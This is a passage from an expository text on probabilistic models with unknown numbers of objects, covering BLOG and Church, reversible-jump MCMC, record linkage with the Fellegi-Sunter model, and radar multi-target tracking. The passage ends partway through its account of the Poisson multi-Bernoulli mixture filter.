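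Older theory did not cover programs like these. A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each random variable and arrows pointing to it from its parents, the variables on which it directly depends. Standard results guarantee that the network defines a distribution if it has no cycles and each variable has finitely many ancestors. An urn with a Poisson prior on the number of balls breaks the second condition. The colour seen in the first draw could depend on the colour of any ball, and the number of balls has no upper limit, so the variable for that draw has infinitely many parents.

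*Approximate Inference for Infinite Contingent Bayesian Networks* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) deals with this by labelling each arrow with the condition under which it is active. The arrow from the colour of ball 7 to the colour seen in draw 1 is active only if draw 1 picked ball 7. In any one world, the colour seen therefore has only two active parents, the choice of ball and the colour of that ball.

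A contingent Bayes net can contain cycles, as long as the arrows in a cycle are never all active in the same world. For example, suppose a coin toss decides which of two dancers, Ann or Bob, leads. If it lands heads, Ann's steps depend on Bob's, and if tails, Bob's depend on Ann's. The diagram has arrows in both directions between their steps, but only one is active in each world.

This flexibility makes faulty programs harder to spot, and Russell notes that whether a program is well-formed is undecidable in general. BLOG allows recursion and infinite types such as the integers, so a program can simulate any computation, one step per time point. It can also include a variable that depends on itself if, and only if, the computation stops. Checking for this cycle would mean determining whether the computation stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this for every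 computation.

Wu (2009), in the seminar slides *BLOG*, describes a simpler test that is sufficient but not necessary. It uses a graph with one node for each type and each random function, and an arrow into each node from everything its definition mentions. If the graph has no cycles and the program also meets conditions on infinite sets like those above, the program defines exactly one distribution. The urn program passes because the colours of the balls and the choices of ball depend on the types but not on each other.

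The test also rejects some sound programs. In a model of aircraft on radar, an aircraft's position at time t depends on its position at time t − 1. The function *State* therefore appears in its own definition, so the graph has an arrow from *State* to itself. But the dependencies stop at time 0, so the program is well defined. Proving this requires considering the time points as well as the function names.

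### How many balls are in the urn?

The urn program is small enough to solve by hand. Let N be the number of balls. To see blue and then green, the two draws must pick different balls, because a ball doesn't change colour. The second draw picks a different ball from the first with probability (N − 1)/N. The first ball is then blue and the second green with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The likelihood is therefore

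P(blue, then green | N) = (N − 1) / (4N)

Each value of N has a prior of 1/4, so the posterior is proportional to the likelihood:

| N | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 6/23 ≈ 0.26 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 8/23 ≈ 0.35 |
| 4 | 3/16 | 9/23 ≈ 0.39 |

The two draws rule out a single ball. They also raise the probability of three or more balls from 1/2 to 17/23, or about 0.74, although nobody has seen more than two. This is because two draws are more likely to come from different balls when the urn holds more of them. Evidence can thus support the existence of objects that nobody has observed. Russell mentions that observations of Uranus led to the discovery of Neptune.

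The support is weak, however. As N grows, the likelihood approaches 1/4, which is only twice its value for two balls, so the posterior distribution of N depends mostly on the prior. If N is uniform on 1 to 100 instead of 1 to 4, the probability of four or fewer balls after the same two draws is only about 2 per cent, and the expected number of balls rises from 3.1 to about 52. The prior cannot be uniform over all whole numbers, because infinitely many equal probabilities cannot sum to one.

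More draws help, but the prior can still matter a lot. Ferris's lecture slides, *BLOG*, describe a test in which ten draws all look blue and the observer gets the colour wrong 20 per cent of the time. Ten blue observations suggest a small number of balls, since a large urn would probably contain some green ones. The test is run with two priors that both look reasonable for an urn of unknown size. If the prior on the number of balls is uniform from 1 to 8, the probability of a single ball is about 0.41. Under a Poisson prior with a mean of 6, it is only about 0.09, and the most likely numbers are three and four, at about 0.16 each.

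An upper limit in a number statement also assigns zero prior probability to any larger number of objects. If somebody emptied the urn in the first program and counted five balls, no possible world would fit the evidence, and the program could not return an answer. A Poisson prior avoids this failure, but it allows only for more balls, not for other kinds of object.

### Church and other probabilistic programming languages

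Unlike BLOG, most languages for probability models assume that the objects are known. In BUGS and Microsoft's Infer.NET, two widely used tools, a fixed program sets up the model, so every possible world has the same random variables with the same connections. Such tools can handle a million patients, but the user has to specify that number.

Milch and Russell also criticise languages in which only yes-or-no facts can be uncertain. To describe a draw from an urn of 1,000 balls, such a language needs 1,000 variables of the form "ball k was drawn". These variables depend on each other, because exactly one of them must be true. BLOG needs only one variable, whose value is the ball drawn.

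Probabilistic programming languages are another way to handle unknown objects. The modeller writes an ordinary program that makes random choices, and the program defines a distribution over all the ways it could run. Each run leaves a trace, the record of the choices made, and conditioning on evidence keeps only the traces consistent with it. In one of Russell's examples, a program rolls three dice, the evidence is that they sum to 13, and the query is whether the second die is even. Of the 216 equally likely traces, 21 have the right sum. The second die is even in 12 of those, so the probability is 12/21, or about 0.57.

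These languages can also express open-universe models, because a program can create a random number of objects as it runs. Russell names IBAL as the first significant one. Church followed in 2008. It extends Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, and attracted cognitive scientists who wanted to model complex forms of learning. Russell's *Unifying Logic and Probability* includes a Church version of the model of regions and houses. The program picks a number of regions, builds a list of that length, and then builds a list of houses for each region. The Church programmer has to construct the world's data structures explicitly, whereas BLOG needs only a number statement for each type.

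The two languages also differ in what an expression means. In BLOG, a function has one value for each argument in any world, so f(1) = f(1) is always true. In Church, every call to a random function makes a new random choice. If f tosses a fair coin, f(1) = f(1) compares two separate tosses and is false half the time.

In the urn example, if *color* were an ordinary random function in Church, calling it twice on the same ball could return blue once and green once. Even an urn with one ball could then produce blue followed by green. The likelihood would be 1/4 for every N, so the posterior over the number of balls would be the same as the prior.

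Church has a remedy called *mem*, short for memoization. A function wrapped in *mem* stores its result the first time it runs with a particular argument and returns that result from then on. In Russell's Church program, *mem* wraps every random quantity, from the number of regions to the alarms. Omitting it in one place would change the model without causing an error message. Sometimes, though, the modeller wants fresh choices, for example when each call stands for a new roll of the same die. In BLOG, each roll would have to be a separate object or have its own index.

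In *Nonparametric Bayesian Logic*, Carbonetto, Kisynski and colleagues extended BLOG with nonparametric priors over the unknown objects and their attributes. The compiler from Wu, Li and colleagues translates BLOG programs into C++, and they say its design could be used for other languages. Noah Goodman, one of Church's creators, later helped develop WebPPL, which is based on JavaScript, and Pyro, a Python library that Uber released in 2017. In both, a loop can still run a random number of times and create a new object on each pass.

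## Inference when the number of objects is unknown

The urn program allows only four possible numbers of balls, so we could compute its posterior by hand. Most open-universe models have far too many possible worlds for that. The usual alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk among possible worlds that spends time in each one in proportion to its posterior probability. In the most common version, Metropolis–Hastings, a program in world s draws a proposal s′ from some distribution q(s′ | s) and moves there with probability min(1, A), where

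A = [p(s′) × q(s | s′)] / [p(s) × q(s′ | s)]

If the program doesn't move, it counts the current world again. Suppose world 1 is three times as probable as world 2, and the program always proposes whichever world it isn't in. It then accepts every move from 2 to 1 but only a third of the moves from 1 to 2, so it spends three quarters of its time in world 1. The acceptance formula uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, so the program never has to compute the denominator of Bayes' rule.

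### Densities with different units

This formula fails when the two worlds contain different numbers of objects. Suppose an aircraft is equally likely to be anywhere along a 100-kilometre line, so the prior density of its position is 0.01 per kilometre. For two aircraft, the joint density is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per square kilometre, so adding the second aircraft multiplies the density by 0.01. In metres, the two densities are 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰, and the multiplier is 10⁻⁵. Changing the units from kilometres to metres would therefore make a program that used these ratios penalise the second aircraft a thousand times more heavily.

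*Reversible jump Markov chain Monte Carlo computation and Bayesian model determination* (Green, 1995) solved this problem by adding random numbers (auxiliary variables) to the smaller world until it has as many dimensions as the larger one. In the aircraft example, one auxiliary variable u, with a density of 0.01 per kilometre, supplies the position of the second aircraft. The program then compares 0.0001 for two aircraft with 0.01 × 0.01 for one aircraft and u. Both values are per square kilometre, so their ratio is 1 in any units.

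In general, a move turns n parameters θ and r random numbers u into n′ parameters θ′ and r′ random numbers u′, where u′ is whatever the reverse move would have to draw. Dimension matching is the requirement that n + r = n′ + r′. The transformation must also be reversible, so that each (θ, u) corresponds to exactly one (θ′, u′). The acceptance ratio, as given by Hastie and Green (2011), in *Model Choice using Reversible Jump Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, is

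A = [p(x′) / p(x)] × [j(x′) / j(x)] × [g′(u′) / g(u)] × |∂(θ′, u′) / ∂(θ, u)|

Here p is the posterior density of a world, j is the probability of attempting this type of move from it, and g and g′ are the densities of the random numbers. The last factor, the Jacobian, measures how much the transformation stretches volume. In one of Green's examples, a move replaces a number θ with θ + u and θ − u, and the reverse move replaces them with their average. The Jacobian is 2, because a unit square of values of θ and u maps to a region of area 2.

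Hastie and Green explain that the Jacobian appears because the program computes the new world indirectly, through a function. It is often mistaken for a correction for the change in dimension. If the move only copies u into the new world, the function leaves volume unchanged and the Jacobian is 1. This is the case in *BINDy* (2024), which uses reversible jumps to find the terms in a dynamical system's equations.

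### A birth move

The simplest jumps are births, which add an object, and deaths, which remove one. Suppose a world has k unordered objects, each with parameters drawn independently from a prior density f. The program attempts births and deaths equally often. A birth draws parameters θ* for a new object from f, and a death removes an object at random.

We can write k different components in k! orders, so the prior density of the unordered set is p(k) × k! × f(θ₁) × … × f(θₖ). A birth therefore contributes these factors to the acceptance ratio:

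| Source of the factor | Factor |
|---|---|
| Fit to the data | new likelihood / old likelihood |
| Prior on the number of components | p(k + 1) / p(k) |
| Prior on the components themselves | (k + 1) × f(θ*) |
| Attempting a death rather than a birth | 1 |
| Choosing this component to die, over drawing it at birth | [1 / (k + 1)] / f(θ*) |
| Jacobian | 1 |

The factors of k + 1 and f(θ*) cancel, which leaves

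A = likelihood ratio × p(k + 1) / p(k)

Under a Poisson prior with mean λ, the second factor is λ / (k + 1). If λ is 3 and the world has five components, this factor is 3/6, or 0.5. If a sixth component makes the data 1.6 times more probable, the program would accept it with probability 0.8. The corresponding death has the inverse ratio, 1.25, so the program would always accept that death.

In a finite mixture, a birth also has to shrink the existing weights so that all the weights still sum to one, which means the Jacobian is no longer 1. A bigger problem is that a component drawn from the prior usually lands where no data support it, so the program rejects most births.

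### Splits and merges

A proposal is more likely to be accepted if it starts from values that already fit the data. Green's main example is a series of coal-mining disasters in Britain between 1851 and 1962. The model assumes that the rate of disasters stays constant between an unknown number of change points. With k change points there are k dates and k + 1 rates, so each extra change point adds two parameters. Green's birth move draws a new date at random. It then uses one more random number to raise the rate on one side of that date and lower it on the other, keeping a weighted average of the two equal to the old rate. The run of 40,000 updates took 45 seconds on a workstation of the time. Among the sampled worlds with exactly one change point, the most probable date was 25 June 1890.

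In 1997, Sylvia Richardson and Green applied the same idea to mixtures of normal distributions, using moves that split one component into two or merge two into one. *Reversible jump Markov chain Monte Carlo and multi-model samplers* (2010) states that a merged component must keep the total weight, weighted mean and overall variance of the old pair. Suppose one component has weight 0.2 and mean 1, the other has weight 0.3 and mean 6, and both have variance 1. The merged component has weight 0.5, mean (0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 6) / 0.5 = 4 and variance 7. A split has to produce six numbers from three, so it draws three auxiliary variables.

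According to *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018), these moves worked better than plain births and deaths, but their performance may deteriorate as the number of components grows. Good proposals for high-dimensional mixtures are also hard to design.

The split and the merge must reverse each other exactly. *Time-partitioning Gaussian Process Mixture Model* (2026), which divides a time series into an unknown number of blocks, warns that if they don't, the formula has no valid Jacobian and the chain samples from the wrong distribution. It also describes a subtler mistake, leaving out the normalizing constants of Gaussian priors. Programmers often do this because the constants cancel when the number of parameters is fixed. Here each block has two parameters with Gaussian priors, so leaving out the constants multiplies a world's weight by 2π times the product of the two priors' standard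 deviations for each block. If both standard deviations are 1, a world with five blocks gains a factor of (2π)³, or about 248, over a world with two. The chain would still run normally, but it would overestimate the number of blocks.

### How the priors affect the count

As in the urn example, even a correct program gives a count that depends on the prior for the number of objects. The count also depends on the prior for each component's *parameters*, which is easier to miss. Suppose an extra component makes the data 1,000 times more probable if its centre falls within a certain interval of length 1, and ruins the fit anywhere else. If the prior spreads the centre evenly over a range of 100 that includes this interval, the average likelihood ratio is about 1,000 × 1/100 = 10, which favours the extra component. If the range is 10,000, the ratio is about 0.1, which counts against the extra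 component. Choosing a wider prior to be cautious can therefore reduce the number of components inferred.

As the prior on the parameters widens without limit, the simplest model gets all the posterior probability, so Green rules out an infinitely wide prior for the coal-mining rates. Richardson and Green used a hierarchical prior, which puts a further prior on the typical spread of the components so that the data can help to set that spread. This does not settle whether the resulting count means anything outside the model.

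### Partial worlds in BLOG

Reversible jumps handle worlds of different sizes, but a BLOG world can be infinite. In a model of aircraft on radar, every aircraft has a position at every future time step, and no program could store or propose all of these positions. *General-Purpose MCMC Inference over Relational Structures* (Milch and Russell, 2006) instead runs the Markov chain over partial worlds, each of which specifies some of the variables and stands for the set of all complete worlds that agree with it.

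They prove that the fraction of samples in which a query is true converges to the correct posterior probability under two conditions. (The chain must also be able to reach every partial world, and must visit each one in proportion to its probability.)

1. The partial worlds don't overlap, and together they cover every complete world that fits the evidence.
2. Each partial world settles the query, which must be either true in all of its complete worlds or false in all of them.

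If partial worlds overlap, the chain can give the wrong answer. Suppose the query is whether a roll of a fair die was even, and the partial worlds are {2, 4, 6}, {1, 3} and {3, 5}. Their probabilities are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 2. The chain would count the 3 twice, so it would give a probability of 3/7 for an even roll instead of 1/2. A partial world such as {1, 2} would violate the second condition, because it doesn't determine whether the roll was even.

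BLOG satisfies both conditions by including only the evidence, the query, and the variables they depend on in that world. For example, a program that works out which citations refer to the same publication does not need to assign titles to publications that nobody cites.

Numbering the objects can also make moves irreversible. Suppose a split move assigns some citations to an uncited publication and always chooses the one with the lowest number. If publication 1 is uncited and the program merges publication 7 into publication 3, a later split would assign the citations to publication 1, so it could never restore the original world. Milch and Russell instead use temporary labels without numbers and multiply by the number of ways to assign real numbers to them. With n publications and m labels, there are n! / (n − m)! ways.

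On four sets of citations, the general engine was about as accurate as a Java program written specially for the task, but took five times as long. For 349 citations, it took 70 seconds to draw 10,000 samples, while the Java program took 14. Both used proposal distributions written by hand.

### Gibbs sampling and compiled code

Without a custom proposal, BLOG's engine picked one variable and drew a new value for it from its distribution given its parents, ignoring the evidence that depended on it. Most of these values fit the evidence badly, so the engine rejected them. Gibbs sampling never rejects a move, because it weights each possible value by how well it fits both the variable's parents and its children, then picks a value in proportion to these weights.

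In an open universe, changing a variable's value can change which other variables exist. *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages* (Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a radar target that is either a plane or a helicopter. Only helicopters have a rotor length, which affects whether the radar picks up a flash from the blades. To evaluate changing the target from a plane to a helicopter, the program needs a rotor length that the current world doesn't contain. The paper's method removes every variable whose relevance depends on the type of aircraft, builds one partial world for each type, and chooses between them by weight. Calculating each weight includes dividing by the number of unobserved variables in that world.

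We can check this division with a simple case. Suppose 20 per cent of aircraft are helicopters and the rest are planes. A helicopter of any rotor length produces a flash with probability 0.4, and a plane does so with probability 0.1. After a flash, the two types are equally probable, since 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The plane world has one unobserved variable, the type, so its weight is 0.08. The helicopter world has two, the type and the rotor length, so its weight is 0.08 / 2 = 0.04. When the program resamples the type, it picks helicopter with probability 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.08) = 1/3. In the helicopter world, it resamples the type on only half of its steps and the rotor length on the rest. The probability of switching on a given step is 1/3 from the plane world and 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 from the helicopter world, so the chain spends half its time in each, which matches their equal probabilities.

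In a test with six radar blips, the new Gibbs sampler converged on the right probability in under a second, while the older engine was still far from it after 30 seconds. In another test, with balls of unknown weight in an urn, Gibbs sampling made no difference. All of the improvement in that test came from compiled code, produced by a compiler that Arora and colleagues had also written for BLOG.

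Swift, the later compiler from Wu and colleagues, goes further. It generates code specific to one model and algorithm, so the program doesn't look up the model's structure at every step. It also counts the references to each variable and drops any variable no longer used in the current world. The times below are in seconds for a million samples on two open-universe models. Likelihood weighting, the simpler of the two algorithms, draws each world from scratch and weights it by how well it fits the evidence. Figaro is another probabilistic programming language.

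| Model and algorithm | Church | Figaro | BLOG | Swift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urn, likelihood weighting | 179 | 176 | 189 | 0.54 |
| Urn, Metropolis–Hastings | 246 | 59.6 | 30.4 | 0.40 |
| Mixture, likelihood weighting | 1,038 | 235 | 261 | 1.1 |
| Mixture, Metropolis–Hastings | 1,057 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 0.60 |

Across all the models tested, Swift was between 12 and 326 times faster than the fastest competing system. These figures measure the time per sample, and compilation doesn't improve how well a chain explores. *Unifying Logic and Probability* reported speedups of over 100 times from compiling BLOG but still described generic inference as too slow, because most real applications needed a custom proposal distribution.

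### Gravitational waves and automatic proposals

Astronomers are preparing to use this kind of inference on data from LISA, a gravitational-wave detector of three spacecraft that the European Space Agency plans to launch in the mid-2030s. The data will contain overlapping signals from tens of millions of pairs of compact stars in our galaxy. Astronomers expect to distinguish roughly ten thousand of these pairs, but they don't know the exact number. Subtracting the sources one by one would carry errors from each fit into the next, so they plan a "global fit" that estimates all the sources together.

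A pair takes about eight parameters to describe, including its frequency, brightness and position in the sky, so ten thousand pairs have about 80,000. Reversible-jump samplers add and remove pairs as they run. Each pair emits at nearly a single frequency, so a sampler can divide the data into narrow frequency bands and propose adding or removing pairs within each. Two pairs with almost the same frequency can still look like one. So far, researchers have had to test these methods on simulated data, for which they know the true list of sources.

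Designing the moves by hand takes a lot of work. *Equation discovery with Bayesian tree-adjoining grammars* (2026), which searches for formulas of varying length, says that reversible jump can be hard to implement because each type of move needs its own function and its own Jacobian. Hastie and Green consider the method itself simple, but think it is difficult to find proposals that the program will accept often enough, because it isn't obvious how a world with three components could be "close" to one with four.

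Several methods automate the search for a good proposal. One picks a point in the new model that corresponds to the current world and tunes the proposal so that the acceptance ratio there is exactly 1. Another, which Green proposed in 2003, approximates the posterior within each model by normal distributions and draws the new parameters from those. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks called normalizing flows to construct proposals. A flow learns to transform a model's posterior into a standard normal distribution and back, so a jump can transform the current parameters, add or drop a coordinate, and transform the result into parameters of the other model. Because the flow is trained on earlier samples or an approximation to the posterior, it may not help find regions that these missed.

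### A chain that never changes dimension

Hastie and Green illustrate the effect of a bad proposal in a model with only two possible dimensions, using the total goals in each of 1,040 English Premiership football matches. The first model is a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, and the second adds a parameter κ that makes the variance larger. Their posterior probabilities are 0.708 and 0.292, respectively.

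To jump to the second model, the sampler has to propose a value for κ. It worked well when the proposals were centred on 0.015, a value estimated from the data, but accepted no jumps when they were centred on 1.0. At an average of 2.5 goals per match, κ = 1 implies a variance of 2.5 × (1 + 2.5) = 8.75, far more than the variance in the data. The chain stayed in whichever model it started in, so estimating the models' probabilities from the samples would have given that model 100 per cent.

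The formula was correct, and an infinitely long run would have given the right answer. But if a jump succeeds once in ten billion attempts, a run of 50,000 attempts has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of including a successful one. Code a hundred times faster would raise that chance to about 1 in 2,000 in the same time.

One way to check a sampler is to start several runs with different numbers of objects. If a run that starts with two objects stays at two, and one that starts with ten stays at ten, the computation has failed, even if the model is good. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because they may all have missed the same region. Hastie and Green warn that beyond a dozen or so dimensions, a few summary statistics can't adequately show whether a chain has converged. Another check is to simulate many datasets from the model, drawing the number of objects from the prior, and see whether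 the probabilities the sampler assigns to each number match how often that number was the true one.

A sampler can pass both checks and still put high probability on a wrong count, because both checks assume the model is correct. Jaynes's robot made no computational error with its fifty bad widgets. If the model is wrong, a longer run or a better proposal only estimates the same wrong answer more precisely.

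## Which observations come from the same object: tracking and record linkage

A program can also miscount objects by grouping its observations wrongly. If Ben Cole and B. Cole are the same person, the village health office has two known typhoid carriers rather than three. Identity uncertainty means not knowing whether two names, records or observations refer to the same object. Pasula, Marthi and colleagues, in *Identity Uncertainty and Citation Matching*, say it arises whenever objects lack unique identifiers or have identifiers that can't be read perfectly. At the time, the citation index CiteSeer listed more than 100 distinct artificial intelligence textbooks by Russell and Norvig from around 1995, based on roughly 1,000 citations of what was essentially one book.

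Statisticians use the terms record linkage and entity resolution for finding the matches when they merge files. Radar engineers use the term data association for assigning each observation to the object that produced it, or to none. Both tasks produce a partition, which divides the observations into groups that each come from a single object. Tracking is easier in one way, because observations arrive in time order and aircraft can't jump across the sky, but harder in another, because some radar blips don't come from any aircraft.

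### The Fellegi-Sunter model

The standard method for records dates from a 1969 paper by Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter. As Binette and Steorts (2020), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, explain, it compares two records field by field. For each field it needs two numbers, the probability of agreement if the records describe the same person and the probability if they describe different people. Here is an example with two fields:

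| | Same person | Different people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames agree | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 |
| Birth years agree | 0.90 | 0.02 | 45 |
| Both agree | 0.855 | 0.0002 | 4,275 |

The probabilities for the same person are below 1 because people marry, clerks misspell names and witnesses misremember dates. The last row is the product of the two rows above it, which assumes that the fields agree or disagree independently.

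Even with a likelihood ratio of 4,275, the probability of a match depends on the prior odds, which Bayes' rule multiplies by the ratio. If the prior odds are 1 to 10,000, the posterior odds are 0.4275, a match probability of about 0.30. If they are 1 to 1,000, the posterior odds are 4.275 and the probability is about 0.81.

The prior odds depend on how many people there are. If each record is equally likely to describe any of n people, two records describe the same one with probability 1/n, so the odds are 1 to n − 1. Pasula and colleagues use the general form of this rule for citations. If the world contains n papers, the prior probability of one particular way of matching k citations to m distinct papers is

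[n! / (n − m)!] × 1/nᵏ

The match probability is therefore 0.81 in a town of about 1,000 people, 0.30 in a town of about 10,000, and 0.004 in a city of a million. The pair of records is the same in all three cases, and only the belief about the population size has changed.

Fellegi and Sunter's rule links pairs with a high likelihood ratio, leaves pairs with a low ratio unlinked, and sends the rest to a clerk. They proved that for any chosen rates of wrong links and missed links, this rule sends the fewest pairs to the clerk. The thresholds can also be based on how much harm each error does. If a wrong link does nine times as much harm as a missed one, and there is no clerk, a pair should be linked only when the probability that it matches is above 0.9.

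Howard Newcombe and colleagues had already run a simpler version of the method on a computer in 1959, linking 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. There were 3.9 billion possible pairs, so the program compared only those whose surnames sounded alike. It found about 98.3 per cent of the true matches, and about 0.7 per cent of its links were wrong.

Later users have often found that the actual error rates differed from the ones they specified. For the 1990 US census, people set the thresholds by "eyeballing" lists of candidate pairs. Binette and Steorts trace the problem to the model's simplifying assumptions. Fields are rarely independent, since two brothers share a surname and may well share an address. Pairs aren't independent either, because if record A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. A program that scores each pair separately can accept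 the first two links and reject the third.

### Citations and casualties

Pasula and colleagues avoided such contradictions by assigning probabilities to whole groupings of citations. Their model treats papers and authors as unobserved objects, and each citation as a possibly garbled description of one paper. The number of papers has a broad prior, so the model allows for papers that nobody has cited. The model draws an author's surname from US census data with probability 0.9 and otherwise generates it letter by letter, which allows for surnames missing from the census data.

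The program searched the possible groupings with a Markov chain that proposed splitting and merging clusters. Pasula and colleagues tested it on four hand-matched sets of 295 to 514 citations. Milch and Russell report that it recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the true clusters exactly. A rival method, which grouped citations by shared words and phrases, recovered only 79 per cent on one of the sets. *Unifying Logic and Probability* adds that citations of the same paper help to interpret each other, because they have to agree on its title and authors.

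When several of the Russell and Norvig citations shared the same unlikely mistakes, the program wrongly put them in a separate cluster, as though they described another book. The citations shared mistakes because people copy from one another's reference lists. The model treated mistakes in different citations as independent, so a repeated mistake counted as strong evidence for a separate book. Pasula and colleagues suggest adding a variable for which citation each one was copied from.

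Rebecca Steorts and colleagues later developed a similar approach for records about people. Their models include unobserved individuals with true attributes, and treat each record as a distorted copy of one individual's attributes. The output is a probability distribution over ways to group the records by person, and therefore over the number of people. A later version, d-blink, runs more than 200 times faster than one of the earlier programs and can handle hundreds of thousands of records.

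Counting war deaths is one of the main applications of record linkage. After the civil war in El Salvador, a United Nations truth commission collected testimony about killings and disappearances, often many years after the event. Its file has 5,395 records. Most have no unique identifier, and some victims appear several times with different dates. In one pair of records, the date and place of death are the same, and the second name looks like a garbled version of the first. Binette and Steorts say the records could describe one man, or a father and son.

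Mauricio Sadinle applied a Bayesian version of the Fellegi-Sunter model to this file in 2014, with a prior that allows only consistent groupings. His *Bayesian Propagation of Record Linkage Uncertainty into Population Size Estimation* (2018) also estimates how many victims nobody reported. Estimates like this use the overlap between lists. If one organisation has 200 names, another has 150, and 50 people are on both, the lists contain 300 different people. The second list includes a quarter of the people on the first, so if the lists are independent, its 150 names are probably about a quarter of all victims, which gives a total of about 600.

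If the linkage misses ten of the 50 matches, the number of documented victims rises only from 300 to 310, but the estimated total rises from 600 to 200 × 150 / 40 = 750. Small linkage errors can therefore cause large errors in the estimated number of undocumented victims, which is a good reason to include uncertainty about the linkage in the estimate instead of settling on one grouping first.

### Why records need small clusters

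A prior that treats every grouping of records as equally likely strongly favors some numbers of people over others. Ten records can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and only one of these has no duplicates, so the prior gives that case a probability of less than one in 100,000. It gives exactly five people a probability of 0.37. Binette and Steorts report that uniform priors on the links led to biased estimates in practice.

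Many priors from ordinary clustering, including mixtures with fixed weights and Dirichlet process priors, are also poorly suited to record linkage because they give each large cluster a roughly constant share of the data. This assumption is reasonable for voters grouped by party, since a party with 10 per cent of 10,000 voters should have about 100,000 of a million. But when records are grouped by person, adding other people to the registry should not give each existing person 100 times as many records.

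Models for records therefore need the microclustering property, which means that cluster sizes grow more slowly than the number of records. One simple way to keep clusters small is to fix the distribution of the number of records per person. If people have 1.4 records each on average, 10,000 records imply about 7,100 people, and a million records imply about 710,000. Most of the extra records belong to new people, and the typical cluster stays the same size. Binette and Steorts credit Zanella and colleagues (2016) with a general family of such models and a faster algorithm for fitting them.

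A suitable prior can't make up for records that contain too little information. With only surname and birth year, agreement on both gives a likelihood ratio of 4,275 to 1 regardless of file size, while the prior odds fall as the population grows. Binette and Steorts describe theoretical work showing that in some settings accurate linkage is impossible unless the number of fields grows with the number of records. Logarithmic growth may be enough, because in this example one more field with a ratio of 45 compensates for a population 45 times larger.

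### Births, deaths and false detections

Radar tracking has the same structure, with blips in place of records. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Data Association for Multi-Target Tracking* (Oh, Russell and Sastry, 2008) sets out a standard model. New aircraft appear at random, at some average rate. An aircraft already present may leave before the next scan, and the radar may fail to detect one that stays. Noise and other sources also cause false detections, called clutter.

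A hypothesis divides all the blips so far into tracks, one per aircraft, plus one set of false detections. No track can have more than one blip per scan. To score a hypothesis, we multiply together a factor for each event in it:

| Event | Factor |
|---|---|
| A new aircraft appears | birth rate |
| An aircraft leaves, or stays | p, or 1 − p |
| The radar detects an aircraft, or misses it | d, or 1 − d |
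| A false detection occurs | clutter rate |

We then multiply by how well the blips on each track fit a plausible flight path.

Consider a radar that produces one false detection per scan on average, sees a new aircraft once in 100 scans, and detects an aircraft with probability 0.9. A single blip far from any track is probably clutter, since the odds that it is a new aircraft are 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 to 1. In the next scan, another blip appears where such an aircraft should now be, in an area one thousandth of the whole region. The expected number of false detections in an area that small is 0.001, while a real aircraft would produce a blip there with probability 0.9. The second blip therefore multiplies the odds by 900, to about 8 to 1 in favour of an aircraft. A third raises them to about 7,300 to 1. (This ignores the chance that the aircraft leaves.)

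Throwing away the first blip would be a mistake, even though it was very likely false. The main tracking methods differ in how long they can wait before deciding whether a blip is real.

### From multiple hypotheses to sampling

The simplest method assigns each blip to the nearest predicted position. It works when aircraft are far apart and clutter is light, but its results can depend on the order in which it processes the blips, and it never revises an assignment.

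Multiple hypothesis tracking keeps several explanations at once. When a blip fits no track, some hypotheses treat it as the start of a new track and others as a false detection, and later scans raise or lower their probabilities. The tracker reports the most probable hypothesis so far. The number of hypotheses grows exponentially. Twenty blips with two possible explanations each already give about a million combinations. Practical systems discard most hypotheses, so they may discard the right one.

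After each scan, joint probabilistic data association computes the probability that each blip belongs to each track. It then uses these probabilities to move each track to a weighted average of the positions estimated from the blips, rather than keeping separate hypotheses. The basic method assumes a fixed, known number of aircraft, so it treats any blip that fits no track as a false detection. It therefore misses a new aircraft unless a separate procedure starts a track for it.

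Exact averaging is also slow, because it goes through every way of matching blips to tracks. In a test by Oh and colleagues with five tracks and 16 blips, there were up to 778,641 possible matchings, and the calculation took 134 seconds. Sampling only some of them usually gave probabilities within 10 per cent of the exact ones in about 34 seconds.

Oh and colleagues then applied sampling to the full problem, with an unknown number of aircraft and several scans at once. Their Markov chain moves between complete hypotheses. Some moves create or delete a track, and others lengthen or shorten a track or swap blips between two tracks. A blip that fits no track counts as a false detection, but a later move can make it part of a new track. The distribution of the samples converges to the correct posterior as the chain runs longer.

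The efficient version requires a track to have at least two blips, so it always counts a lone blip as false. It also limits how many scans in a row can miss an aircraft. If the radar detects an aircraft 70 per cent of the time, for example, four scans will include at least one detection with probability 0.99, so a short limit rarely loses an aircraft. An aircraft that goes undetected for longer than the limit would be counted as a new one when it reappears.

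In their simulations, the sampler clearly beat multiple hypothesis tracking when there were many aircraft, frequent missed detections and heavy clutter, and in one example it was also 20 times faster. Since they designed the sampler and chose the test conditions, we can't infer from these results how often it would do better under other conditions.

### Aircraft that nobody has detected

In the methods so far, an aircraft enters the calculation only once it has produced a blip. Random-finite-set filters instead put a probability distribution on the whole set of aircraft, including how many there are. The simplest, the probability hypothesis density filter, keeps only the expected number of aircraft per square kilometre at each place, called the intensity. A blip that fits no known aircraft slightly raises the intensity around it, without any decision about whether to start a track.

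The Poisson multi-Bernoulli mixture filter keeps an intensity only for aircraft that the radar has never detected. For aircraft that may have been detected, it considers many possible ways of matching blips to candidate aircraft, and for each one it keeps a list of candidates with their probabilities of existing. An early form appeared in *Hybrid Poisson and multi-Bernoulli filters* (2012), and *Poisson multi-Bernoulli mixture filter* (García-Fernández, Williams and colleagues, 2017) derives the filter with less mathematical machinery.

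Every blip adds a new candidate, in case it is the first detection of some aircraft. If no earlier candidate produced the blip, the new one exists with probability

r = e / (e + c)

where c is the clutter intensity at the blip, and e is the intensity of blips expected there from undetected aircraft. After each scan, the filter multiplies the undetected intensity by 1 − d, the probability that the radar missed an aircraft that was there.

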